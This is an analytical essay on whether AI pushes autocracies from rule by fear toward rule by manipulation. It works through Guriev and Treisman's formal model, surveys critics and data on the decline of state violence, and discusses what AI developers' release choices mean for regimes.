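# Whether AI moves autocracies from fear to manipulation, and what AI developers owe

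## Rule by fear, rule by manipulation, and what AI could change

An autocracy is a state whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. Its rulers still need most people to obey them. For much of the twentieth century, political scientists usually explained this obedience by terror. A newer explanation is that many autocrats today, who kill and jail far fewer people than Stalin or Mao did, stay in power mainly by managing what citizens believe about them.

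AI should help rulers who rely on persuasion, because it can write fluent text for almost nothing, and rulers who rely on fear, because it can read everyone's messages. It is not obvious which kind of ruler gains more, how long the gain lasts, or what the companies that build AI owe the people living under these rulers.

### Two ways of holding power

The distinction between rule by fear and rule by manipulation comes from *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019). A dictatorship based on fear deters opposition through violence that it publicizes. When Francisco Franco, the general who ruled Spain until 1975, wanted the whole country to notice an execution, he sentenced the person to strangulation "with press coverage". Muammar Gaddafi of Libya mocked rulers who killed their opponents in secret and boasted that his own enemies had died on television.

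Guriev and Treisman argue that horrific punishments serve a purpose beyond sadism. A state with few police and poor records catches only a small share of disloyal acts, so it makes the punishment horrific enough to offset the low odds of being caught.

An informational autocracy survives by convincing citizens that the leader is competent, and it uses little open violence. Guriev and Treisman later renamed it "spin dictatorship". They treat Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, as its pioneer. Lee recalled lecturing China's premier, Li Peng, after the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. When communist students had occupied school buildings in Singapore, Lee said, he cordoned off the area, cut the water and electricity, and waited. He told the parents that dysentery was about to spread, and the parents ended the sit-in. Lee said Li had instead staged a "grand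 show" while the world's television cameras were in Beijing for a visit by Mikhail Gorbachev. Li replied that China's leaders were "completely inexperienced in these matters".

Lee still used coercion, but he chose a form that looked dull on television and gave the parents an innocent reason to act. So the theory allows informational autocrats to use coercion, though it holds that open violence hurts them more than it hurt Franco, because it damages the image of competent government they depend on. In Ukraine in 2000, a tape that seemed to implicate President Leonid Kuchma in a journalist's killing set off demonstrations that eventually led to the Orange Revolution.

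Propaganda is much older than informational autocracy. Hitler and Stalin wanted to remake what their citizens valued, whereas an informational autocrat only wants them to believe that he runs the country well. Elected politicians want that too, and Guriev and Treisman concede that the boundary between informational autocracy and low-quality democracy is fuzzy. The greatest threat to that belief is the informed elite, the minority who can see how well the ruler performs and could tell everyone else. The key factors in the theory's formal model are the size of that minority and how easily the state can dominate the media.

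Many regimes mix fear and manipulation. Treisman told Ferenc Laczó in *Democracy Depends on Those Who Are Harder to Fool* that as of 2015 more than 40% of leaders in non-democracies were spin dictators, fewer than 20% were pure fear dictators, and the rest were hybrids. Those shares rest on his and Guriev's own coding and predate ChatGPT by seven years. Treisman counts Xi Jinping's China as a fear dictatorship that uses high technology to intimidate more effectively, and cites the televised confessions that dissidents there are forced to make. He thinks Russia moved from spin to fear between 2018 and 2022. He believes rulers make that change when spin stops working, and sees it as a sign of weakness. Regimes can move in either direction, so there is no reason to assume that a new technology pushes all of them the same way.

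Both kinds of ruler use four tools.

- **Propaganda** is the messages a state spreads to shape what citizens think. Totalitarian rulers preached a complete ideology and demanded sacrifice for it. Spin dictators take credit for good news and blame bad news on foreign enemies or the world economy.
- **Censorship** keeps information from citizens. Augusto Pinochet stationed censors in every Chilean newspaper, magazine and broadcaster. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary starved critical radio stations of state advertising, which left them easy prey for buyers friendly to the government.
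- **Co-optation** means buying the silence or support of people who could harm the regime. Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief in Peru paid television stations million-dollar bribes to slant their coverage.
- **Repression** is coercion of opponents, from summonses and detention to killing. Fear dictators advertise it. Spin dictators disguise it, for instance by charging a dissident with an ordinary crime: the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny faced an accusation of illegal elk hunting.

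The borders between the tools are loose. A bribe to an editor is co-optation, and its result is censorship.

### What a language model does, and who controls it

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is an AI system that a developer trains on an enormous quantity of text so that it can write, classify, translate and program. States used to hire people for all of that work. Molly Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, told Rory Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that when she began her research, large numbers of people did most of the censorship by reading posts to find the objectionable ones. To use invented but realistic numbers, checking ten million posts a day at ten seconds each would occupy about 3,500 censors on eight-hour shifts. A model can do the first sort in their place and pass only the doubtful cases to a person.

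Intelligence officers who want to meddle in a foreign election have always needed staff who write the language like natives. AI translation removes that need, which The Digitalist Papers' *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2026) gives as a case where AI makes it easier for officials to do something they already wanted to do. A ministry with few engineers can also ask a model for the software that links its databases or runs its fake accounts.

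Face recognition is a different and older kind of AI. Jennifer Pan, a Stanford scholar of Chinese political communication, reminded Truex that China had cameras nearly everywhere before language models existed. Language models mainly help interpret what surveillance systems collect.

A developer's control over these uses depends on how it releases the model. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls or rents, and customers send it requests over the internet. The developer can refuse a request or close an account, and its own government can also restrict access. According to *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026), a US export-control order in June 2026 barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched them off for everyone until the controls ended on June 30.

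An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behavior. Anyone with the hardware can run it without the developer's consent, and nobody can recall it. Pan regards this as good news for citizens, since the leading Chinese models are open-weight and users can retrain them to weaken their political censorship. But an interior ministry could also retrain a model to stop refusing to draft a list of troublemakers.

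Either kind of model needs compute, the processing power that specialized chips supply, usually in large data centers. Training an advanced model takes a great deal of it. Running one takes far less per request, but a state would still need plenty to read a whole population's messages every day. Even with a free model, an autocrat must buy chips or rent time on someone else's. Gunitsky, a political scientist, expects most autocracies to rent their most capable systems from abroad because they cannot build them at home.

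### When AI would change how autocrats rule

AI moves an autocracy toward manipulation only if it improves manipulation more than it improves repression. Cheaper propaganda does not necessarily lead a ruler to rely on it more, because AI makes other methods of control cheaper too. Suppose that keeping a province quiet costs a ruler 100 through friendly news coverage and 120 through policing, counting both money and the risk of backlash. He chooses coverage. If AI then halves the cost of coverage to 50 but cuts the cost of policing by two-thirds to 40, he switches to policing, even though propaganda is cheaper than before.

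The comparison is harder to make in practice than in the example. Rulers may use both tools at once, since a regime that jails a journalist also needs to justify it. Surveillance can also make repression less visible. If cameras and software identify nearly every organizer, the ruler no longer needs to publicize punishments, as Franco did, to make up for the organizers who escape, and a few days' detention may be enough. This would suit a spin dictator too. Guriev and Treisman note that surveillance technology already helps such rulers pick out troublemakers before they act. A fall in visible violence is therefore weak evidence of a turn to manipulation unless we also know whether people comply because they think well of the ruler or because they expect to be arrested if they don't.

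AI makes a regime last longer only if citizens' distrust, the ruler's own mistakes and disloyal insiders don't cancel out what the ruler gains from it.

Distrust is mostly a problem for the spin dictator, whose method works only while the public doesn't notice it. Readers who suspect that a machine wrote some of the praise may discount all of it, and Pan observes that social media users already fill comment threads with guesses about what is AI-generated. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) extend the worry to rule by fear. They argue that people who keep running into automated censorship and surveillance may lose confidence in the institutions behind them, and that low trust tends to go with more protest.

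Any system that sorts people by risk makes mistakes. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that somebody has to decide how suspicious a person must look before the system flags them. A low threshold flags innocent people and angers them, while a high one misses real opponents. Citizens also learn which words to avoid, and local officials falsify the figures they report to their superiors, so the ruler may end up with more data but a less accurate idea of what is going on.

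Experts disagree about how AI will change autocrats' dependence on insiders. Autocrats have always depended on censors, policemen and clerks who may shirk, leak or plot. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, expects AI surveillance to let rulers root out the officials who stall and leak. Gunitsky accepts that AI can watch subordinates or replace them, but thinks the ruler then comes to depend on a small group of engineers whose work he cannot judge and who could delay an alert when he most needs it. Lian, in an October 2026 article for the Journal of Democracy, adds that even after a dissident is spotted, the men who make the arrests can still refuse.

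Most writing on the subject takes one of three positions.

The first is that AI favors the autocrat. In an essay that Truex quotes, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, argues that today's autocracies are limited by how cruel the people who carry out their orders are willing to be, and that AI would remove this limit.

The second is that AI mostly makes what autocrats already do cheaper. Pan stresses that regimes ran information campaigns and mass surveillance before generative AI, and that public attention remains scarce no matter how much text is produced. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts little lasting change in opinion and expects the main effect to be cheaper monitoring and production for less capable actors.

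The third is that AI also helps the autocrat's opponents. Steve Feldstein and Shreya Joshi make this case in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, in the introduction to a collection of essays published in September. They acknowledge that AI gives autocrats "scale, speed, and efficiency", because security forces can search messages, bank records, location data and drone footage far faster than by hand, and falling running costs make such searches affordable for poorer states. On the index they use, the average level of digital repression across countries rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. But activists can use the same technologies to organize and expose corruption. Feldstein and Joshi cite Hungary, where new channels outside state-controlled media helped to unseat a powerful incumbent, and Nepal and Bangladesh, where young protesters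 with smartphones forced leaders from office.

The two halves of that argument are not equally well supported. Digital repression has risen as AI has spread, but also as elected leaders have turned against democratic institutions, a trend Feldstein and Joshi describe too, and the index alone is not enough to separate the two. The cases of successful resistance mostly involve phones and social media. They show that an information technology can hurt a ruler, but they are little evidence of whether a language model helps a protest movement as much as it helps a police force.

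Nearly all the gains that Feldstein and Joshi list for rulers are in surveillance, and they see these gains spreading to states with little capacity. Guriev and Treisman think repression is often already the cheaper method in poor countries. If both claims are right, cheap AI could entrench rule by fear in those countries, even while it makes manipulation easier in richer ones.

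## How rulers survive by appearing competent

Rule by manipulation works only if citizens draw the wrong conclusion from the evidence they have. *How Modern Dictators Survive* (Guriev and Treisman, 2015) presents a mathematical model of when that happens. Each method of control in the model has a price, so we can lower one, as AI might, and work out how the ruler and the citizens respond.

### Who knows what

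The ruler in the model is either competent or incompetent. Competence means roughly the ability to defend the country and to grow the economy, or at least not wreck it. Only the informed elite knows whether the ruler is competent, and it is too small to overthrow the ruler alone. The public could, but it has to guess at the ruler's competence.

Citizens guess whether their ruler is competent partly from their own living standards. The economy has good and bad years, and good years come more often under a competent ruler. People see what they consume, including public services, but they don't see national income or how much of it the ruler spends on manipulation. In a good year, an incompetent ruler gives citizens only what a competent ruler could provide in a bad year, and spends the difference on controlling what they hear. A citizen whose wages have stagnated can't tell whether the ruler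 is competent and had a bad year, or is incompetent and diverted the gains from a good one.

Citizens also hear state propaganda, which always claims that the leader is competent but doesn't always convince them. A competent ruler can prove the claim for free, while an incompetent one has to pay to fake the evidence and is more likely to succeed the more he spends. Guriev and Treisman count anything that makes the claim more believable as propaganda, including slanted news, paid internet trolls, and even a quarrel with a foreign power that gives the ruler someone to blame for a weak economy.

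Finally, citizens may hear from the elite. Guriev and Treisman assume that elite members can hide evidence of incompetence but can't convincingly smear a competent ruler. So if even one damaging message gets through, citizens know the ruler is incompetent and revolt. They also revolt if the propaganda is unconvincing, because a competent ruler would never produce it.

If neither happens, citizens compare the ruler with a replacement drawn from the same pool of potential rulers. They keep him as long as their estimate of his competence is at least θ̄ − K/β, where θ̄ is the share of potential rulers who are competent, K is how much a revolution would hurt the citizens, and β is how much they benefit from having a competent ruler. The more a revolution would hurt them, the lower the estimate they will accept.

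Guriev and Treisman argue that people have reason to listen even to a ruler who has every reason to lie. Faking competence costs money, and incompetent rulers sometimes spend that money on something else, so a convincing performance is still some evidence of competence. They cite Russian polling from 2015, when 69% of respondents got their national news mostly from state television, although 70% used the internet at least monthly. Only 21% thought television gave a full and objective picture, but another 46% believed they could get a lot of useful information from it.

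### A worked example

This illustration uses invented numbers and a simpler setting than Guriev and Treisman's, with one kind of news and no elite. Citizens start with a belief of 0.5 that their ruler is competent. Good news appears with probability 0.8 if he is competent and 0.3 if he is not. After good news, the belief that he is competent rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or 0.73. Without good news, it falls to 0.22 and citizens revolt.

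Now the incompetent ruler buys propaganda, which raises his chance of producing good news from 0.3 to 0.6. Citizens who know this find good news less convincing, and after hearing it they put the probability that the ruler is competent at only 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 0.57. If they revolt when that probability is below 0.5, good news still keeps him in power, and propaganda has doubled his chance of survival. If they revolt when it is below 0.6, they revolt even after good news, and he loses the 0.3 chance of survival he had without propaganda.

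The outcome also depends on whether citizens are right about what he is doing.

| Ruler buys propaganda? | Citizens think he does? | Belief after good news | Incompetent ruler's survival if they revolt below 0.5 | Incompetent ruler's survival if they revolt below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.73 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.57 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.73 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| No | Yes | 0.57 | 0.3 | 0 |

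Citizens' suspicion of propaganda can bring down a ruler even if he buys none. It would bring down a competent ruler too, because citizens would no longer believe his good news, and they revolt when they think the probability that he is competent is below 0.6.

A threshold of 0.6 is higher than any in Guriev and Treisman's basic model, where a replacement is no better on average than the current ruler was at the start. It fits a country with a popular opposition leader whom people expect to do better.

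An incompetent ruler who faces such citizens would like to buy just enough propaganda to raise his chance of good news to 0.53, because their belief in his competence would then stay at 0.6. But citizens can't see how much he buys. If they assumed 0.53, he would gain by secretly buying more, and they know this. They can believe he is holding back only if propaganda is expensive enough to deter him from buying more, and AI makes it cheaper.

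### Dividing the money

In a lucky year, an incompetent ruler has a surplus to divide among his tools for staying in power. Leaving the police aside for now, he survives only if his propaganda convinces people and no damaging message from the elite reaches them, so his chance of survival is the product of the probabilities of these two events.

This is why propaganda complements both censorship and co-optation. If propaganda convinces people half the time, raising the chance that the elite stays silent or unheard, from 0.4 to 0.8, increases the ruler's chance of survival from 0.2 to 0.4. If propaganda convinces people nine times in ten, the same change increases the ruler's chance from 0.36 to 0.72.

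Censorship and co-optation substitute for each other because they do the same job. A ruler gains nothing by blocking the newspaper of an owner who has already taken a bribe, or by bribing an editor whose articles the censor will stop anyway. In the basic model the ruler therefore picks one. That result depends on treating all members of the elite as alike. Guriev and Treisman show that if some members have more scruples than others, the ruler may bribe the less scrupulous and censor the rest, and the two tools then reinforce each other.

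Peru under President Alberto Fujimori looked more like this mixed case. His intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, paid the main television channels more than $36 million a year in bribes and reportedly offered one channel $19 million. Guriev and Treisman take these figures from a 2004 article by John McMillan and Pablo Zoido. One channel, Frecuencia Latina, kept investigating Montesinos and the military anyway. The government accused its main owner, Baruch Ivcher, of failing to renounce his Israeli citizenship when he became Peruvian 13 years earlier. It stripped him of Peruvian citizenship, and a court gave his stake in the channel to shareholders loyal to Fujimori.

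Before AI, Montesinos controlled television by paying station owners for their loyalty, and very little of the money went on writing. AI can produce a news script for almost nothing, but it doesn't obviously lower the price a station owner asks.

Guriev and Treisman's equations imply that AI may raise the amount a ruler spends on bribing the elite. When he relies on bribes, his chance of survival equals his surplus divided by the sum of two costs. The first is the cost of fully convincing propaganda, and the second is the cost of buying the elite's silence if that silence would guarantee his survival. In an invented example, the surplus is 60 and each cost is also 60. He survives with probability 60/120, or 0.5, and spends 30 on propaganda and 30 on bribes. If AI halves the cost of propaganda, his chance of survival rises to 60/90, or 0.67, and he spends 20 on propaganda and 40 on bribes.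 The elite can charge more because the propaganda is working, which makes it more likely that the elite's testimony would be what brings him down.

If bribes become too expensive, the whole elite joins the opposition and the ruler splits his money evenly between propaganda and censorship. Making these tools cheaper helps him more in this case. Halving the cost of both quadruples his chance of survival, as long as citizens keep believing what they hear.

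In some countries, either bribery or censorship can be stable. When one group refuses a bribe, the ruler spends that money on censorship and propaganda instead. More censorship discourages other groups from speaking out, since fewer people would hear them. But more convincing propaganda makes speaking out more worthwhile, because otherwise the public will stay fooled. If this second effect is stronger, each refusal leads to more. Guriev and Treisman give the examples of Morocco, whose monarchy has long preferred patronage and barely restricts the internet, and Iran, which in 2013 had the world's strictest limits on online content. They also find that when both outcomes are possible, the ruler is safer with bribes, so a regime that censors heavily may be stuck with the less safe method.

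### Why open violence is a last resort

The ruler can also spend money on police, which makes revolt harder. In the model, he uses police sparingly as long as his other tools can keep him in power, because a dollar spent on those tools protects him more than a dollar spent on police. Large-scale repression appears only after co-optation and censorship have failed. Citizens who see it can therefore infer that the ruler is incompetent, since a competent ruler wouldn't have needed it.

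Rulers of this kind seem to understand the danger of visible repression. When an associate suggested death threats against an uncooperative station owner, Montesinos refused: "Remember why Pinochet had his problems. We will not be so clumsy." Lee Kuan Yew criticized Mahathir Mohamad, Malaysia's prime minister, for arresting his rival Anwar Ibrahim under a security law in 1998 instead of on an ordinary criminal charge, which would have hidden the motive. Anwar then appeared in court with a black eye, and according to Lee, Mahathir agreed that the beating had been a "disaster".

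Open violence against protesters can backfire. Guriev and Treisman cite a study of 46 cases between 1989 and 2011 in which a government killed more than 25 people while responding to an unarmed protest. The crackdown set off further mobilization in 30% of the cases and defections from the security forces in 17%. These are serious risks, though most of these crackdowns did not bring more people out. Backfiring was more common in richer countries and where the opposition had its own media.

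Violence against members of the elite is easier to hide. In the model, the ruler can pay smaller bribes if he credibly threatens punishment, and he does so when the public is unlikely to find out. *Information Control in Autocracies*, a review by Talgatova (2026), cites research, including her own, which found that disguised repression can reduce public support for dissidents more effectively than open repression.

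The case for manipulation over force also depends on Guriev and Treisman's assumption that no ruler can afford enough police to make revolt pointless. They write that a ruler who could afford this would always choose it and never use the other tools. Whether AI surveillance will make it affordable is an empirical question that their model can't settle, because the model assumes it is unaffordable.

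### The size of the elite and the ruler's reputation

A larger informed elite costs more to bribe and censor. Guriev and Treisman (2020), in *A theory of informational autocracy*, conclude that manipulation works better for rulers than open violence once the elite is large enough, but gives way to democracy when the elite is too large to bribe or silence.

To check that such an elite exists, Guriev and Treisman used Gallup World Poll data for 2006 to 2017, from interviews with about 1,000 people a year in each of more than 120 countries. They treated a completed higher education as a rough sign of being informed. In autocracies, graduates approved of the national leadership less than other people did, whereas in the most democratic countries they approved at least as much. Where the media weren't free, graduates were also less likely to believe they were, by up to almost 8 percentage points.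 This fits the theory, though graduates might dislike autocracy for reasons unrelated to knowing more about the ruler's record.

AI could make the informed part of the public larger or smaller. A farmer joins it if he can ask a chatbot why fertilizer prices doubled and get an honest answer, but a state that controls the chatbot can prevent him from getting one.

Whether citizens know that propaganda is cheap matters as much as the price itself. In a version of Guriev and Treisman's model where income can take many values, the ruler spends more on manipulation when propaganda becomes more expensive, and leaves citizens less to live on. Citizens know that faking is hard, so they trust a convincing message more and tolerate a poorer life. By the same logic, if AI makes propaganda cheap and everyone knows it, the ruler has to deliver better living standards. This assumes that citizens reason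 like statisticians and know roughly what propaganda costs. Real people may take years to learn that a thousand enthusiastic comments now cost next to nothing, and in the meantime the ruler gains.

A ruler's reputation also changes with each year he survives. Suppose that a competent ruler has a bad year with probability 0.2, and an incompetent one has a good year with probability 0.3, after which he shares out no more than a bad year's income. If manipulation works half the time, citizens see mediocre living standards and hear nothing damaging with probability 0.2 under a competent ruler and 0.15 under an incompetent one. Each such year is mild evidence of competence, so citizens' belief that the ruler is competent rises from 0.5 to 0.57 and then to 0.64. If manipulation works nine times in ten, the probability under an incompetent ruler rises to 0.27. Citizens' belief then falls from 0.5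 to 0.43 and then to 0.35, until they revolt regardless of what they hear. Better manipulation tools can therefore make a ruler safer in a given year but still shorten his time in power.

### Rulers who don't need to be believed

Several scholars doubt that autocrats survive mainly by looking competent. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression*, object that Guriev and Treisman assume manipulation and repression are substitutes, even though Nazi Germany used both Goebbels's propaganda and Himmler's police. In their own model, censorship hides bad news from the ruler as well as the public, so a ruler who censors everything doesn't know when to send in the police. The ruler blocks as much bad news as he can while keeping its absence reassuring to the public, and uses force when bad news gets out.

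Suppose, again with invented numbers, that citizens think it 40% likely that things are going well and obey only if they think it at least 50% likely. The ruler can block two-thirds of the bad news and needs the police 20% of the time. If citizens instead think it only 20% likely that things are going well, he can block only a quarter of the bad news and needs the police 60% of the time. Gehlbach and colleagues conclude that the balance between manipulation and force depends on how hard people are to persuade, not on what force costs. They suggest that Putin's Russia may be an example of a regime that became more oppressive as its people became harder to persuade. Propaganda in their model always praises the ruler, so people learn nothing from it, and making it cheaper with AI would change nothing. Widespread distrust of official information would make the ruler rely more on the police.

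Gitmez and Sonin (2023), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, go further and argue that repression makes propaganda work better. In the worked example, propaganda failed when citizens revolted below 0.6. If harsher punishment lowers that threshold to 0.5, the same propaganda doubles the ruler's chance of survival. Repression can also remove skeptics, leaving an audience that is easier to convince. Gitmez, Molavi and Sonin (2025), in *Propaganda and Repression in Diverse Societies*, add that propaganda is less effective in diverse societies, so rulers there have to rely more on repression. If these arguments are right, a technology that makes both tools easier to use would probably increase both, without a general move from fear to manipulation.

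The political scientist Haifeng Huang argues that propaganda can work without convincing anybody. By filling every classroom and screen with praise that people privately mock, a state shows how much it controls. In a 2015 study of Chinese college students, Huang found that those with more exposure to political education were no more satisfied with the system of government, but were more likely to think the state was strong and less willing to take part in dissent. Talgatova describes later work in which anti-protest messages similarly discouraged people from protesting by signaling the regime's willingness to crack down. This mechanism should weaken when text becomes easy to produce. A display of strength impresses people because a weak government couldn't manage it, and anyone can now produce a million posts, though compulsory classes and military parades still take as many resources as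 before.

Margaret Roberts (the Molly Roberts whom Truex interviewed) argues that much of censorship works through friction rather than belief or fear. A page loads slowly, or search results bury a story. People who want the information badly enough will still find it, but most don't want it that badly, and many never notice that anything is missing. Guriev and Treisman cite her finding that blocking a website outright pushes Chinese users to get around the national firewall, while technical friction does not. Their model, in which one uncensored message from the elite can topple the ruler, probably overstates how much he has to block, since in Roberts's account a damaging article can stay online for years without hurting him.

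Roberts also describes flooding, in which the state crowds out an unwelcome story with other material. Language models make flooding far cheaper. They may also reduce friction, since a person who would never search through ten slow pages might still ask a chatbot one question.

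## Whether violence has fallen in autocracies

Killing and mass imprisonment by autocrats fell a long way between the 1970s and the early 2010s, but several regimes have since returned to open force. In January 2026, Iran's security forces killed thousands of protesters within about three days. Both the fall and the return to violence seem to have begun before language models existed, so neither a further fall nor a further rise would tell us much about AI.

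### Counting killings and prisoners

Guriev and Treisman built a dataset called Authoritarian Control Techniques, which covers leaders who first took power after 1945 and held it for at least five years in a row in a non-democracy. They counted a country as a non-democracy if it scored below 6 on Polity IV, a widely used rating that runs from −10 for full autocracy to +10 for full democracy. They used more than 950 sources, including human rights reports, truth commissions and newspapers, to estimate how many political killings each leader's state committed up to 2015.

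Guriev and Treisman define political killings broadly. They count assassinations, executions, the shooting of unarmed protesters, and every death of a political prisoner in custody, even when the authorities blamed natural causes. They exclude deaths in fighting between two armed sides. For each leader, they divided the total by his years in office, then grouped the leaders by the decade in which they took power. They trust the numbers only to an order of magnitude, which is enough to distinguish Uganda's Idi Amin (tens of thousands of killings a year) from Argentina's Jorge Videla (thousands) and Uzbekistan's Islam Karimov (hundreds).

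| Share of leaders who | Earlier cohort | 2000s cohort |
|---|---|---|
| had more than 10 political killings a year | 62% (1980s) | 28% |
| did so, counting only leaders who served ten years or less and had no civil war | 61% (1970s) | 17% |
| held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year | 59% (1970s) | 16% |
| held more than 100 political prisoners in their worst year | 88% (1970s) | 44% |
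| faced allegations of torturing dissidents | 96% (1980s) | 74% |

The 2000s cohort has only 32 leaders, so 28% is nine people. Still, eleven more would have to be over the threshold to match the 1980s cohort, which would be a large error in the data.

The table's second row covers two reasons the fall could be an illusion. Civil wars, which tend to bring other killing with them, have become rarer since the 1990s, and rulers who took office recently have had less time to commit violence. When Guriev and Treisman dropped every leader whose term overlapped with a civil war or major insurgency, and compared only leaders who had left office within ten years, the fall was steeper.

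The same change appears within countries. In Morocco, sources reported about 16 state killings a year under King Hassan, who died in 1999, and fewer than one a year under his son. There are exceptions. The worst is Bashar al-Assad of Syria, who took over in 2000 and averaged nearly 1,500 killings a year.

### What the count can miss

The chart of killings ends with leaders who took office in the 2000s, so it omits Xi Jinping, Kim Jong Un and Nicolás Maduro. It also omits killings after 2015, so a ruler who was mild until then and brutal afterwards counts as mild.

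The more obvious worry is that recent violence is hidden, since the theory predicts that modern autocrats will conceal it. Guriev and Treisman reply that human rights groups and global media watch far more closely than they did in 1970, so the sources probably miss more of the older killings than the recent ones, and violence may have fallen more than they measured. This seems right for massacres and large prison populations, which are hard to keep secret for long, but it is less convincing for a single poisoning that a government can deny.

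The count also covers only the harsher kinds of coercion. Raúl Castro held Cuban dissidents for a few days at a time, while his brother Fidel had jailed some for more than ten years. Guriev and Treisman's figures include these short detentions, because they count anyone held for more than a few hours, but they leave out dissidents who lose a job, an apartment or a passport.

Finally, the mix of non-democracies changed. Their number fell from 108 in 1977 to 68 in 2015, and the share of leaders who first came to power by election rose from 14% in the 1970s cohort to 56% in the 2000s cohort. A leader who wins an election, even a crooked one, has less need to use violence to gain power. So some of the decline in violence probably comes from which regimes survived and how their leaders came to power, rather than from rulers learning to do without terror.

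### Speeches and surveys

Guriev and Treisman also asked whether the two kinds of autocrat talk differently. They compared speeches to the general public by seven fear dictators, including Stalin, Hitler and Kim Jong Un, six democratic leaders, and five informational autocrats: Vladimir Putin, Hugo Chávez of Venezuela, Rafael Correa of Ecuador, Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan and Lee Kuan Yew. They left out wartime speeches, used English translations, and counted words from three lists. The violence list had 142 word stems, such as "massacre", "blood" and "prison".

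Violent words made up 1.41% of what fear dictators said, compared with 0.51% for informational autocrats and 0.65% for democrats. The difference between the two types of dictator is statistically significant (p < 0.01). Informational autocrats used more words about economic performance, 2.28% compared with 0.99% for fear dictators. Stalin's public addresses were about as violent as the prosecutors' closing argument in the war crimes trial of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, while Lee's speeches were almost like an International Monetary Fund briefing.

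Guriev and Treisman chose these few leaders partly by whose speeches they could find. The comparison also makes it hard to separate the effect of the kind of rule from that of the period, because four of the seven fear dictators came to power before 1945 and all the informational autocrats' speeches date from 1980 or later. Fidel Castro's case helps a little, since he ruled into the 2000s and talked about the economy more than the other fear dictators did, yet still used more violent language than any of the democrats.

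In surveys, graduates in autocracies were more critical of their leaders than other citizens were. Unhappiness doesn't explain this, because graduates reported much higher satisfaction with life than everyone else. Income doesn't explain it either, because education was still associated with lower approval of leaders after Guriev and Treisman controlled for income.

But Gallup had no polls from North Korea or Syria and only one from Cuba, so nearly all the autocracies in the sample are informational ones. There are therefore too few polls from fear dictatorships to check whether graduates there are just as critical. If they are, the finding applies to educated people under any autocrat and is weak evidence about manipulation.

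### Why violence fell

The evidence that violence has fallen is much stronger than the evidence for any particular cause. Guriev and Treisman favor the spread of higher education as an explanation because it makes crude repression harder and more costly, and they show that education rose as violence fell. They also list other possible causes, including the end of the Cold War, the international human rights movement, new information technology and the decline of ideologies that had justified harsh treatment of enemies.

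Rulers may have had a more personal reason to reduce violence. Among autocrats who left office between 1946 and 2013 after at least five years, 36% of those with no recorded political killings suffered exile, prison or death within a year, compared with 86% of those responsible for more than 10,000 killings a year. Guriev and Treisman don't claim that the killings caused these outcomes, but rulers could conclude that killing was risky for themselves without any theory of information.

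In the 2023 Democracy Paradox interview *Sergei Guriev Revisits Spin Dictators*, Guriev emphasized changes outside the autocracies themselves. Western governments stopped excusing brutal allies for being anti-communist, and global media made brutality hard to hide from Western voters. He admitted that this makes the theory hard to test, because if global modernization is what matters, it affects every country at about the same time and leaves very few independent observations.

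The cause affects how likely the change is to last, because foreign pressure can weaken when the international climate changes, while an educated population stays educated. Ekiert and Dasanaike (2024), in *The Return of Dictatorship*, argue that foreign pressure has weakened. They write that autocracies' share of world output rose from a tenth in 2000 to 35% by 2024, and that these states now trade with, arm and shield one another. On this account, rulers adopted soft autocracy partly for show, to satisfy Western lenders and diplomats, and are dropping it as those lenders and diplomats lose power over them.

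### Turkey and Russia go back

Guriev and Treisman suggested in 2019 that Turkey might have returned to open dictatorship after the failed coup of 2016, when Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government detained tens of thousands of people. By 2023 Turkey relied much more on fear but still used spin. Erdoğan won re-election that year with 52% of the vote, and Guriev told Democracy Paradox that he was "indeed popular", although Erdoğan had kept the mayor of Istanbul off the ballot and hundreds of journalists were in jail.

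Russia's change was sharper, by Guriev's account. He calls the 2014 annexation of Crimea a spin dictator's war because it was quick, almost bloodless, and fought by soldiers whom Putin at first disowned. The Kremlin also preferred deniable methods at home, and Guriev counts the 2020 poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny among them. But Navalny's videos were drawing millions of viewers, sometimes tens of millions, and competing with state television. In 2021 the government stopped calling him a fraudster and declared his organization extremist, and the police crushed the protests over his arrest. A poll then found that 52% of Russians feared a return to mass repression.

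According to Guriev, Putin still hoped to keep the old system when he invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and expected to win in three or four days. Instead there were protests and open letters, and independent media gained viewers so quickly that it alarmed the Kremlin. Within about a week, Putin decided on full censorship and open repression.

Guriev and Treisman don't think cases like this refute their argument. In a June 2025 essay, *More modern autocrats govern with manipulation instead of violence*, Treisman repeated that killings and imprisonments fell significantly from the 1980s to the 2010s, and added that even spin dictators often go back to older methods in a crisis. Both see such reversals as signs of weakness. In Project Syndicate in February 2023, Guriev compared Russia's reversal with Venezuela's, where the much duller Maduro replaced the charismatic Chávez. He argued that Putin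 knew his popularity was falling and had only terror left.

The polls do not fit this well. Ekiert and Dasanaike cite the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, which put Putin's approval at 71% before the invasion and 87% in September 2024. Some respondents are surely afraid to answer honestly. Political scientists measure how many with a list experiment. They ask half the sample how many of five named politicians they like, and ask the other half the same question with the ruler's name removed. The difference between the two averages gives the ruler's support without any respondent having to reveal a view of him. Guriev said such studies put the share of frightened respondents in Russia at 10% to 15%. Subtracting 15 points from the September 2024 figure would still leave Putin's approval at 72%.

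Guriev could answer that Putin's rating recovered only because he had silenced everyone who might have lowered it, and the share of Russians who are afraid may have grown since those studies. Even so, fear and approval seem to have risen together in Russia. This is roughly what we would expect if repression makes propaganda work better, as Gitmez and Sonin argue in the work described in the last section. If Putin had only terror left, approval should not have risen along with fear.

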